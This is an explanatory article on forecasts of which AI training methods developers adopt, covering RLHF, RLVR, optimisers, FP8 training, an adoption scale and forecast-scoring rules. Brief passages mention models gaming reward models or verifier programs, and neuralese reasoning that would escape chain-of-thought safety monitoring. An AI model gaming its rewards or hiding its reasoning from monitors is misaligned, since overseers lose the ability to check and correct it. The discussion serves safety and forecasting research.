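# Expert Forecasts of Which AI Training Methods Would Be Adopted: The Record and How to Use It

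## How AI models are trained and what an adoption forecast says

A training method is a procedure for setting the numbers inside an AI model. An adoption forecast is a prediction that developers will use a particular method to build their main models, or that they will drop one they already use. Researchers have made such forecasts since at least the mid-1990s. Checking one requires some knowledge of what the methods do.

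### The stages of training

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and repeating this step produces a whole answer (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions or even trillions of numbers that start out random and are adjusted to useful values during training.

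Pretraining comes first and usually takes the most computation. The model processes a very large body of text and at each position outputs its probabilities for the next token. The error at that position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. This error is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows large as *p* approaches 0. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the correct answers are already in the text and nobody has to label anything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger model processed 5.5 trillion tokens in its main pretraining run.

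Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a base model that continues the question "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy. Post-training is everything developers do to the model after pretraining.

The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to imitate the responses. This step uses the same error measure as pretraining but different data. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe others copied, used roughly 10,000 such examples. By late 2024, the open Tülu 3 recipe used about a million, most of them written by other AI models.

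Imitation needs someone to write a good answer. It is often easier to look at two answers and pick the better one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on that. People compare pairs of answers. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to output a single score that agrees with those choices. In the last step the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training shifts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In symbols, training looks for the model π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

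average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the model before this step, KL measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, warns that such a stand-in can be "flattered, padded, and fooled". Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a related method that takes less compute, learns from the same pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

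The name RLHF covers a range of practices. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, it means reinforcement learning against a reward model that others had already trained and released, with no new human labels.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the result, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one or running tests on code. The model samples several answers to each of many problems, training adjusts its parameters to make the correct answers more likely, and the cycle repeats over the same problems, sometimes hundreds of times. The model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves, because all its attempts earn the same reward. Many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, according to Lambert. Models trained this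 way tend to write out a long chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that comes before the answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first successful models of this type. RLVR's weakness is that if the program tests for something slightly different from the real goal, the model will learn that instead.

Pretraining took most of the training time or compute for both models for which good figures exist. Olmo 3's larger reasoning model took about 47 days of pretraining and 9 of post-training. Lambert puts R1's reinforcement learning at 147,000 processor-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for its base model. Both figures date from 2025, and he expects the post-training share to keep growing.

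The order of stages given here is common, but not all developers follow it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A single final model then learns to match more than ten of these specialists on text that it generates itself, a technique called on-policy distillation. DeepSeek also had the model grade answers against written criteria, replacing the usual reward model and its single score. Other Chinese developers and NVIDIA have published recipes that use the same kind of distillation, though Lambert finds that developers are far from unanimous about it. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published full recipes, which limits how well anyone can check forecasts about their methods.

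### Optimisers and architectures

Every stage above needs an optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the parameters. For each parameter, the training software computes a gradient: how much the error would rise or fall if that one number moved slightly. The simplest optimiser moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error. AdamW, for years the standard choice for language models, refines this. At each step it changes a parameter *w* as follows:

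new *w* = *w* − η × *m* / (√*v* + ε) − η × λ × *w*

*m* is a running average of recent gradients, and *v* is a running average of their squares. Dividing *m* by the square root of *v* evens out the step sizes, so that a parameter with consistently large gradients does not take overly large steps. The learning rate η sets the overall step size, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and the last term pulls every parameter slightly towards zero. Newer optimisers such as Muon work on whole tables of parameters at once instead of one number at a time.

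A model's architecture is the layout of the computations that its parameters feed into. It is separate from the training method, which includes the optimiser, and developers can change either one and keep the other. Most current language models are Transformers, an architecture from 2017 built around "attention", an operation that lets each token draw on information from the tokens before it. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten rivals by holding the architecture fixed and changing only the optimiser. DeepSeek-V4 changed both architecture and training. Its compressed form of attention and its new connections between layers are architectural changes, while its switch to Muon and its distillation stage are changes to training. A forecaster who predicts "a new kind of model" without saying which of these will change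 could claim success after a change to either.

### Working, winning and being used

An adoption forecast predicts that developers will use a training method. People often use the same wording for two other predictions, that the method will train a good model at all and that it will beat the alternatives in a fair comparison.

Suppose a university group invents an optimiser that reaches the same quality with 5% less computation, and other groups replicate the result. A large developer estimates that switching would take four months of engineering to rebuild its training software, and would risk ruining a run that costs tens of millions of dollars. Buying 5% more computing time is cheaper, so the developer keeps its current optimiser. Someone who correctly predicted that the new optimiser would work would still have been wrong to predict that developers would use it.

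Wen and colleagues list a series of papers claiming that a new optimiser trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, or more. Much of that advantage came from weak baselines. In a setup that many of the papers had borrowed, adjusting AdamW's learning rate alone could double its speed. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no other optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast, and for the largest models in the study, at 1.2 billion parameters, the best was about 1.1 times as fast. The ranking also depended on the amount of training data. Muon led when data were modest relative to model size, but two other optimisers overtook it when data were plentiful. In 2025 Wen and colleagues could name only one prominent model, Kimi K2, that had switched from AdamW to one of the new optimisers. DeepSeek-V4 switched to Muon the following year. A method with a small advantage in small experiments may therefore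 be adopted or neglected.

Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, offers a reason why existing alternatives are neglected. He argues that leading developers will not risk a new paradigm as long as making the current kind of model bigger keeps producing better results, and that they will try these alternatives only when progress stalls. This is plausible for wholesale replacements but fits smaller changes less well, since DeepSeek replaced its optimiser and one of its post-training stages in a single release even though its progress had not stalled.

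### The kinds of forecast

Predictions about training methods come in several forms, some easier to check than others. Bets between named people are usually the easiest, because both sides have something at stake and so have a motive to agree on terms and a date beforehand. Conference talks are a richer source but a less precise one, since a speaker may call a method the future without saying when or for whom. The closing remarks of papers are vaguer still. "A promising direction" could mean that the method will work, that it will beat other methods or that it will spread, and authors have an obvious stake in their own method.

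How much a survey tells us about adoption depends on the question it asked. In early 2025, Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up language models was unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence. That question was about whether scaling would reach a distant goal, so a respondent could doubt that it would and still expect every developer to go on scaling for years. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, asked language researchers for their own views and for a guess at their colleagues' answers. The guesses were wrong on a wide range of issues, which is a reason for caution when one researcher reports what "everyone" in the field expected. Some surveys are ongoing. The panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts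 and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, for example, answers new questions every month.

Scenarios describe a possible future as a story with dates. The best known in this area is *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* reproduces a passage from it in which models stop reasoning in words and instead pass long strings of internal numbers to themselves, which the scenario calls neuralese. A story like this makes the mechanism and its consequences clear, but it does not by itself include the probability its authors assign to each event, and nobody can apply a scoring rule without one.

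### Reading a market price as a probability

Prediction markets express a forecast as a probability. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose the price is 38 cents. A trader who thinks the event has a 50% chance expects to gain 12 cents per contract by buying, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 20% expects to gain by selling, which pushes it down. The price settles where buying and selling balance, and people read a price of 38 cents as a probability of 38%.

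Manifold's *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* is an example of such a forecast about training ("SOTA" means state-of-the-art). In December 2025, prices on the site, which runs largely on play money, implied a 22% chance by 1 July 2026, 38% by the start of 2027 and 87% by the start of 2030. Each figure includes the earlier ones, so the implied chance of a first appearance in the second half of 2026 was 38% minus 22%, or 16%. Trading was thin, and a handful of people could have moved any of these numbers.

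The economist Charles Manski objected in 2004 that little theory supported reading prediction market prices as probabilities. Traders differ in their beliefs and their willingness to take risks, so different sets of opinions can produce the same price. Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006) with models of trading in which the price is usually close to the traders' average belief. This supports using prices to estimate what traders believe, but only data from settled contracts can show whether the prices are calibrated, meaning that events priced at 38% happen 38% of the time.

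Betting and prediction markets have an uneven record. Bettors in more than 20,000 horse races overrated outsiders and underrated favourites. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) reviews the long literature on this pattern. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) analysed 23 million sports trades on Kalshi, an American exchange, and found that prices were well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but much less so as the deadline approached. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports that calibration also varies with subject and trade size, and that pooling subjects can hide the differences. Manifold advertises that its forecasts fall within four percentage points of the true probability on average, but that average covers politics, sport and much else, so it is little evidence of accuracy on a thinly traded question about how companies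 will train their models.

The wording of a contract also affects what its price means. The creator of the Manifold market *Will the state-of-the-art AI model use latent space …?* reserved the right to settle it by personal judgement, so the price reflected traders' guesses about the creator's judgement as well as about AI.

### Who relies on adoption forecasts

Whenever researchers choose a project, they implicitly forecast which training methods developers will adopt. A doctoral student who spends four years improving RLHF is assuming that developers will still use something like it at the end, even if the student never puts a probability on it.

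Developers and chip makers commit far more money. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists one chip, the TPU 8t, for large-scale pretraining and another, the TPU 8i, for reinforcement learning and for running finished models. A customer who expects reinforcement learning to take a growing share of the computation will want a different mix of the two chips than one who expects pretraining to stay dominant. The start-up Etched built a more specialized chip that runs only Transformers. The company says it bet on that architecture in 2022, and it spent the next two years building the chip. Replacing RLHF or AdamW would not make the chip less useful, but a successor to the Transformer would make it close to useless.

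Safety researchers also depend on these forecasts, because some of their techniques assume a particular kind of training. For example, reading a model's chain of thought for signs that it is planning something harmful works only while models reason in text that people can follow. In *AI 2027*, once models reason in neuralese, researchers have to ask a model to summarise its own thoughts or use limited tools for interpreting its internal numbers. The Manifold market on neuralese belongs to a safety paper, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. If it relies on readable reasoning, it holds only while developers keep training models to reason in words.

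## Deciding when a method counts as standard

A training method usually spreads in steps. Researchers publish it, a developer releases a model that uses it, a leading company uses it to build its best model, and other companies may follow. Years can pass between steps. Two people who agree on all the facts may therefore disagree about whether a forecast came true, because one counts a method as adopted when the first product uses it and the other when the whole industry does. Recording a date for each step avoids this disagreement.

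### A scale of adoption

| Level | What has happened | What proves it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published result | Researchers have trained a model with the method and roughly matched or beaten the usual one | A paper with enough detail for others to repeat the work |
| 2. One released model | Outsiders can use a model that its developer trained with the method | The release, plus the developer's account of how it trained that model |
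| 3. One leading developer's main model | A leading developer has used the method for the most capable general model it offers | A technical report or official statement about that particular model |
| 4. Most leading developers | More than half of them use the method in their main models on the same date | Separate evidence for each developer on a list fixed in advance |
| 5. A large share of training compute | The method accounts for at least half of the computation that leading developers spend on training their main models | Figures for each model's total computation and for the method's part in it |

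The word "standard" is best kept for level 4. The cut-offs of one half are conventions, and a forecaster can choose others if they write them down beforehand. The verdict depends more on which companies are listed as leading developers. A list of six American companies and a list of six Chinese ones could lead to opposite verdicts on the same method on the same day, so anyone who draws up the list after the deadline can choose the verdict.

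A method can reach either level 4 or level 5 without the other. If every developer uses a method for a short final stage, it is standard but takes little computation. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1, for instance, used only about 5% as much processor time as training the base model. Conversely, one company by itself could bring a method to level 5 if it had far more hardware than its rivals. A chip maker cares mostly about level 5, while a safety researcher whose technique depends on a certain kind of training cares about levels 3 and 4.

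The scale also works for predictions that developers will drop a method. A method stops being standard when half or fewer of the listed developers still use it, which can happen long after a rival method has reached level 3.

### What outsiders can find out

The best evidence comes from technical reports on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A good report names the method, the training stage where the developer used it, and the parts of the model it wasn't applied to. The report is still the developer's own account, and few outsiders can afford to check it by repeating such a large training run.

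A model's downloadable files are weak evidence of the number format used to train it. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) documents that NVIDIA released the same post-trained models in both 16-bit and 4-bit versions in October 2026, so neither file format shows how NVIDIA trained them. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small team that did much of its training arithmetic in 8-bit numbers but saved the parameters in 16-bit ones. Files can also suggest more low-precision training than took place. In *BF16 when?*, a discussion thread about the Chinese model Kimi K3, one user inferred from the lack of a 16-bit version that its developer, Moonshot, had "natively trained" it in a 4-bit format. Another user quoted Moonshot's technical report, which says the 4-bit format was used only from the supervised fine-tuning stage onward, after pretraining.

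A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests, risks and safeguards, published at release. For closed models it is often the only substantial official document, but the part on training tends to be short and general. It can prove that a company uses human feedback or reinforcement learning, but it rarely specifies the optimiser or number format. If a method isn't mentioned, that is not evidence of whether the company uses it.

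Employees sometimes reveal more in talks, interviews and posts. A signed statement about a named model is good evidence about that model. A remark that everyone in the field now uses some method is much weaker evidence, because language researchers guessed their colleagues' views badly when surveyed. The people who know most are also usually bound by confidentiality.

Press reports based on unnamed sources can establish that a project exists and roughly how big it is. On 6 August 2026 the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that ByteDance was training a model with more than 5 trillion parameters. A day later the *Financial Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, put the figure at up to 10 trillion. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 carried both figures in *曝字节训10亿参数大模型，或超Mythos 5，张一鸣、梁汝波先后发声* (2026), although its headline gives one billion, and noted that ByteDance had not responded. Both reported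 figures may have been accurate, because one source said that ByteDance would decide the size later. If the parameter count is this uncertain, details of the training method from such sources deserve even less weight.

When a developer discloses nothing, outsiders can try to infer what it did. For *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, the forecasting and data group Epoch AI looked for companies with enough hardware for very large training runs, and for models that scored as well as others known to have used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This approach gives a rough idea of how much computation a developer used, because more computation tends to raise scores. It is little help in identifying the training method, since different methods can produce equally good models.

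Secrecy delays judgments about whether a method is standard. Even open developers may release a model before explaining how they trained it. Kimi, for example, launched K3 in July 2026 and promised the training details in a later technical report. Secrecy also biases these judgments, though the direction is hard to know. If closed companies adopt a method first, the public record dates its adoption too late. But open developers often have less hardware, which gives them more reason to try methods that need less compute, so a count of published recipes can make those methods look more common than they are. The record probably also omits failures, because a team that tries a method and drops it has little reason to publish that.

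### Worked example: training in 8-bit numbers

Number formats are a good test of the scale because many technical reports mention them. A number format sets how many bits a computer uses to store each number. For several years most developers trained language models in BF16, a 16-bit format. FP8 uses eight bits, which saves memory and can in theory double the speed of the main calculations on chips built for it. The choice of format is part of the training method because a developer can train the same architecture in either one.

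Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022), in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, proposed two versions of FP8 on behalf of NVIDIA, Arm and Intel. In the version called E4M3, one bit gives the sign, four bits give an exponent *e* and three bits give a fraction *m*. For most bit patterns:

value = ± 2^(*e* − 7) × (1 + *m*/8)

The largest number E4M3 can hold is 448, and between 1 and 2 its values are 0.125 apart. The other version, E5M2, has coarser steps but reaches 57,344. The proposal recommended E4M3 for parameters and for the intermediate values that pass between layers, and E5M2 for gradients.

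Before converting a table of numbers to E4M3, the training software multiplies it by a scaling factor that brings the largest entry close to 448. If one entry is much larger than the rest, small entries can round to zero. For example, if the largest entry is 1,000, the factor is 0.448, and an entry of 0.001 becomes 0.000448. This rounds to zero because the smallest positive number in the format is about 0.002. Much of the engineering in FP8 training deals with this loss of small values.

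FP8 reached level 1 in September 2022, when Micikevicius and colleagues reported training language models of up to 175 billion parameters in simulated FP8. They rounded numbers to values the format allows but did the arithmetic in 16 bits. The largest model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 6.68, against 6.65 for the 16-bit version at the same point in training. This was good evidence that FP8 would preserve model quality, but the simulation could not show any gain in speed.

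Level 2 depends on what counts as a release. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (November 2023) reports that the company trained a model on 5,000 NVIDIA chips in "fp8 mixed precision", using about 10²⁵ operations. The model narrowly misses level 2 because the public could not yet use it, and it still needed safety training before it could run the company's chatbot. The announcement also did not specify which calculations used FP8.

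DeepSeek-V3 meets the conditions for both level 2 and level 3. DeepSeek released the model's parameters in December 2024, and its benchmark results were close to those of the best closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the large matrix multiplications ran in FP8, while attention, normalisation, the input and output layers and the routing of tokens between sections of the model stayed in higher precision. DeepSeek gave each strip of 128 intermediate values and each 128-by-128 block of parameters its own scaling factor, so that an extreme value affected only others in the same strip or block. In trials on two smaller models, the training error with FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the error with BF16.

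DeepSeek also made the doubtful claim that it had validated FP8 training on an "extremely large-scale model" for the first time. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the figure Inflection had announced a year earlier. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the company made the safer claim that no large open-source model had been trained in FP8 before.

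Level 4 requires a list of developers, such as Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Moonshot and OpenAI at the end of 2025. Four of these six would make a majority. DeepSeek counts as a user of FP8. Moonshot does not. It stored some values in FP8 for *Kimi K2* (2025) but avoided FP8 arithmetic because early tests had pointed to a risk of worse performance. Meta is a doubtful case. It said that it used FP8 to train its Llama 4 models efficiently, but gave figures only for the largest, Behemoth, which it abandoned before release because of poor performance, as the computing specialist Lockwood notes in *Llama 4*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have published no comparable account of their main models. The number of users was therefore between one and five, so the evidence cannot settle whether FP8 was standard.

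Larger datasets have the same gap. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) used a language model to search technical reports and code for the training format of 837 notable AI models, and found it for only 272. Misreadings were a smaller problem, with 8 errors in a hand-checked sample of 194. Epoch AI noted that early adopters of a new format tend to be among the developers using the most computation, and that many recent high-profile models come with few training details. Its figures may therefore date the spread of a format too late.

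Level 5 is even harder to establish. FP8 operations made up 72% of the computation for *Puro-2B*, but that model has about two billion parameters and was trained on consumer graphics cards. Nobody has published such a breakdown across the leading developers.

| Level | Earliest firm evidence for FP8 | Lag from September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published result | Micikevicius and colleagues, September 2022 | 0 |
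| 2. One released model | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 27 months (14 if Inflection's announcement counts) |
| 3. One leading developer's main model | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 27 months |
| 4. Most leading developers | None by December 2026 | Unknown: no public proof after 51 months |
| 5. A large share of training compute | None by December 2026 | Unknown: no public proof after 51 months |

The starting date matters as much as the end date. *Efficient Post-training Quantization with FP8 Formats* (2023) traces training in 8-bit floating-point numbers back to a 2018 paper. Counting from that paper instead of from September 2022 lengthens the lag to level 3 from 27 months to about six years. September 2022 is the better start for large language models, because the 2018 work tested networks that classify images. But someone arguing that AI developers are slow to adopt new methods could choose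 2018 without misstating any fact.

Results from smaller developers help explain why FP8 spread slowly. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) gives a training speedup of about 10% from switching to FP8, and *Puro-2B* gives 36%, both well short of the theoretical doubling. The team behind *Apertus* (2025), an open multilingual model, switched late in pretraining and gained 26%, but after 300 billion tokens the error rose noticeably and they returned to their earlier settings. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), whose researchers included staff of the South Korean company NAVER Cloud, had warned of this. They asked whether FP8 was profitable rather than merely possible, since failed runs and extra tuning can cost more than the faster arithmetic saves.

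FP8 may never become standard, because a newer 4-bit format reached a released model before anyone could show that most leading developers had adopted FP8. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) kept DeepSeek's FP8 training system but added 4-bit training for some parameters after pretraining. NVIDIA went further and pretrained *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) in its own 4-bit format, NVFP4, with an average training error within 0.4% of BF16.

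### Wordings that nobody can settle

The forecast "FP8 will be standard by the end of 2025" is ambiguous unless it defines "standard". In October 2023, *FP8-LM* already described the industry as having moved to 16-bit precision "and now even 8-bit precision", while *InfiR2* still called BF16 the "current de facto standard" in 2025. A sympathetic judge could point to DeepSeek and Meta and call the forecast right, while a strict one could call it wrong.

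"FP8 will replace BF16" has a different fault, because the meaning of "FP8" can be stretched. *Training and inference of large language models using 8-bit floating point* (2023) recounts that several competing 8-bit formats already shared the name in 2022. Later variants differ more. NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* distinguishes ordinary FP8 from MXFP8, which has a separate scaling factor for every 32 numbers, and from the 4-bit NVFP4. Most people would accept MXFP8 as a kind of FP8, but if NVFP4 becomes standard instead, the forecaster may be tempted to say that the prediction was about low precision in general. The phrase "Transformer-like" in the wager between the researchers Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle is similarly open to dispute.

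The forecast "By 31 December 2026, most leading developers will train their main models in FP8" has a deadline, but no one is assigned to decide whether it came true. Several developers will have published nothing by then, and two honest readers can draw opposite conclusions from the same files, as users discussing Kimi K3 did. People who disagree about whether OpenAI's Astra still reasons in text face the same difficulty.

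### A template for a forecast

A forecast that a judge can settle has a form like this:

> By *deadline*, at least *number* of *named developers* will use *method, with what it includes and excludes* for *training stage or share of the work* in *a specified model*. *Named judge* will decide on *later date* from *permitted evidence*, and will treat undisclosed cases according to *rule*. The forecast probability is *p*.

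Epoch AI forecast in May 2025 that FP8 "could be the standard by around 2028". It reasoned that earlier formats had reached half of new models in about three years and become the default within five. That is a sensible use of past cases, but nobody could score the sentence as it stands. In the template it might become:

> By 31 December 2028, at least four of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Moonshot and OpenAI will have run most of the matrix multiplications in pretraining their main model in an 8-bit floating-point format. Any scaling scheme counts, but 4-bit formats do not. The main model is the most capable general model that the developer offers to the public on that date. On 30 June 2029, a named researcher with no stake in the result will decide whether the forecast came true, using technical reports and signed statements by the developers.

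The condition refers to matrix multiplications because developers report them, but almost none publish the exact share of their computation. The six months between the deadline and the decision leave time for late technical reports.

The hardest part is deciding how to treat developers that don't disclose whether they use a method. One option is to count the forecast as true if four developers confirm that they use the method, count it as false if three confirm that they don't, and cancel it otherwise. This rule uses only what developers have confirmed, but it would have cancelled the question for 2025, and it will tend to cancel forecasts about the most secretive companies. The other option is to count an undisclosed case as a no. Every forecast then gets a result, but forecasters have to predict disclosure as well as adoption. Someone who gives an 80% chance that at least four of the developers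 will use FP8, and a 50% chance that, if they do, at least four will confirm it, should state 40%. Publishing both the 80% and the 40% is useful, because only the 40% can be scored, but the 80% shows what the forecaster expects developers to do.

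## Collecting old forecasts and scoring them

Few old forecasts about training methods follow the template above. Many lack a probability, and some lack a date. Anyone measuring their reliability has to choose which forecasts to count, decide what each one meant and pick a scoring rule, and each choice can change the result.

### Fixing the sources first

A collection of the forecasts people still talk about is quick to assemble, but it can't be used to estimate how often forecasts in general are right. The remembered forecasts tend to be spectacular failures, plus some successes that the forecasters themselves keep mentioning, so they have been selected for how they turned out.

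The State of AI Report shows how large this effect can be. The venture capitalist Nathan Benaich has published this slide deck every year since 2018, and each edition ends with up to ten predictions for the next twelve months. The report's web page *The Calls We Got Right* presents eleven of these predictions. Ten were hits and one was a partial hit, a hit rate of 91%. For all 69 predictions that Benaich had graded by October 2026, the rate was 48%. The page also gives the full figures, but a reader who remembers only the examples will think the hit rate is almost twice what it was.

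The remedy is to choose the list of sources before reading any of their forecasts. The list might be every edition of one annual report, every invited talk at one conference between two dates, or every answer to one survey. The collector then records every dated statement in these sources about what developers will use, however dull. A source with no such statements stays on the list with a count of zero. A famous quotation from outside the list can illustrate a point but is not counted.

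Scoring also needs a rule for repeated forecasts. Air Street Press' *The State of AI Report 5 years* (2023), a retrospective from the publisher's newsletter, admits to having "repeatedly predicted the demise" of some AI chip start-ups. The 2021 and 2022 editions each contain such a forecast, and both were wrong. Both can reasonably be kept, since the forecaster made the mistake twice, but they are not two independent tests of judgement.

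People seldom publish the forecast that nothing will change, and no list of sources will fully solve this problem. A researcher who expects AdamW to remain the usual optimiser for another five years has little reason to announce it. Benaich deliberately avoids such forecasts because, according to the State of AI Report's accuracy audit, they "would score well and say nothing". Written forecasts therefore lean towards change. If most methods stay in place from one year to the next, written forecasts can have a low hit rate even when people in the field are mostly right about what will happen.

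Later recollections are a poor substitute for documents written at the time. According to Air Street Press, the boom in generative AI "won't have come as a surprise to loyal State of AI readers", because the report had covered early progress in language models since 2018. The report did cover that progress, but none of the eight forecasts in its 2018 edition was about language models. People who know how something turned out overestimate how strongly they had expected it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The same retrospective says that people "were excited about AutoML for architecture search", a way of having software design the network, before the Transformer made the search look unnecessary. That may well be true, but nobody can count it as a missed forecast without a name, a date or a claim about what developers would do. Recollections like this are useful for working out which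 old documents to read.

### Keeping the original words

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, published a table of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed it every year since. One row, reprinted in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), forecasts that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" will emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he counts this as correct because large language models became the accepted next big thing in 2023, though he says he had no idea that it would be them. His summary of the forecast there leaves out "beyond deep learning". With those words included, large language models would not count, because they are deep neural networks. Readers can check the wording because Brooks has never altered the original text of his table.

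The State of AI Report has a similar case, despite a promise in its accuracy audit that nobody edits a forecast's wording after publication. One 2023 forecast was that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running finished models. According to a note in the report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), which lists every forecast with its verdict, the 2024 edition broadened "acquires" to "acquires or builds". That edition then graded the forecast a hit, partly because large cloud companies were building their own chips, and cited no acquisition. A collector should save a dated copy of the earliest version and score the forecast as worded there.

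Some forecasts are worded too vaguely to score. One forecast still open for 2027 reads, in full, "AGI 2027", with no definition of artificial general intelligence and no test for it. Other wording can seem clear until someone tries to apply it. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits a prediction that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. Its author first decided that the prediction had failed, then found the case more ambiguous.

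When a statement has two reasonable readings, the safest course is to score it both ways and report both results. A collector who chooses a reading after the outcome is known will tend to choose the one that supports their own argument. Statements with no workable reading should stay in the collection, labeled "unscorable". If they were dropped, a forecaster with many unscorable statements could end up with the same record as one whose statements could all be scored.

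The last thing to record is the forecaster's stake. An inventor wants a method to spread, an investor may own shares in a company that sells it, and an employee may be defending a choice the employer has already made. Sceptics have stakes too. Brooks, who predicts that humanoid robots will stay far clumsier than people beyond 2036, has a company that sells a different kind of robot to warehouses and factories. He may still be right. With enough forecasts, a collector can compare the hit rates of people who had something to gain and people who didn't.

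### Four scoring rules

The hit rate is the number of forecasts that came true divided by the number settled. It is easy to understand and needs no probabilities, but a cautious guess counts the same as a confident claim.

Half credit counts a partial hit as half a hit:

(hits + ½ × partial hits) / settled forecasts

The score then depends on what the grader counts as partial. The State of AI Report counts a forecast as partial if it got the direction right but missed a specific condition, such as the size of an event or the company behind a trend. Its ten forecasts from 2025 were graded as two hits, five partials and three misses. The hit rate is 20%, and giving partials half credit raises the score to 45%.

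The Brier score uses the probability that the forecaster stated:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, which is a useful baseline.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* supplies real numbers. A survey by the AI Digest, an educational website, asked 421 people whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were during 2025. For three of the risks, the median answers and outcomes were:

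| Would OpenAI raise its rating for this risk? | Median probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes | (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 30% | Yes | (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | Yes | (0.65 − 1)² = 0.12 |

The average score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Most of the penalty comes from the weapons question. The hit rate looks better, because the median was on the right side of 50% in two of the three cases.

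A fourth question, about persuasion, had a median forecast of 40%. OpenAI deleted that category from its framework, so the organisers cancelled the question. If they had counted it as a "no", the Brier score would have fallen to 0.23, which is better than forecasting 50% on every question. In a small set, the rule for cancelled questions can affect the score as much as the forecasts do.

Most old forecasts about training methods didn't include a probability, so they can't be given a Brier score. Reading "will" as 100% doesn't help, because every forecast then scores either 0 or 1 and the average is the share that were wrong.

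Error in years is the actual date minus the forecast date. This measure suits adoption forecasts because methods often do spread eventually, but faster or slower than expected. It requires knowing which date the forecaster meant. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set the arrival of superhuman AI in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The error therefore depends on whether it is measured from 2027 or from a median.

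Predicted events that haven't happened yet cause a bigger problem. If someone predicted in 2015 that a method would be standard by 2020, and it still isn't in late 2026, the error is at least six years and nobody knows the final figure. Leaving such cases out removes the worst errors and makes the forecaster look more accurate, so this one should be kept and recorded as "at least six years".

### A forecast that came true two years late

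Suppose a researcher in December 2020 gave a 70% chance that most leading developers would use a certain method by the end of 2022, but it took until the end of 2024 for most of them to use it.

| Rule | Score | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0 | The deadline passed without the event |
| Half credit | 0 or ½ | It depends on whether the grader accepts lateness as partial success |
| Brier score | 0.49 | (0.70 − 0)² |
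| Error in years | +2 | The direction was right and the date was two years early |

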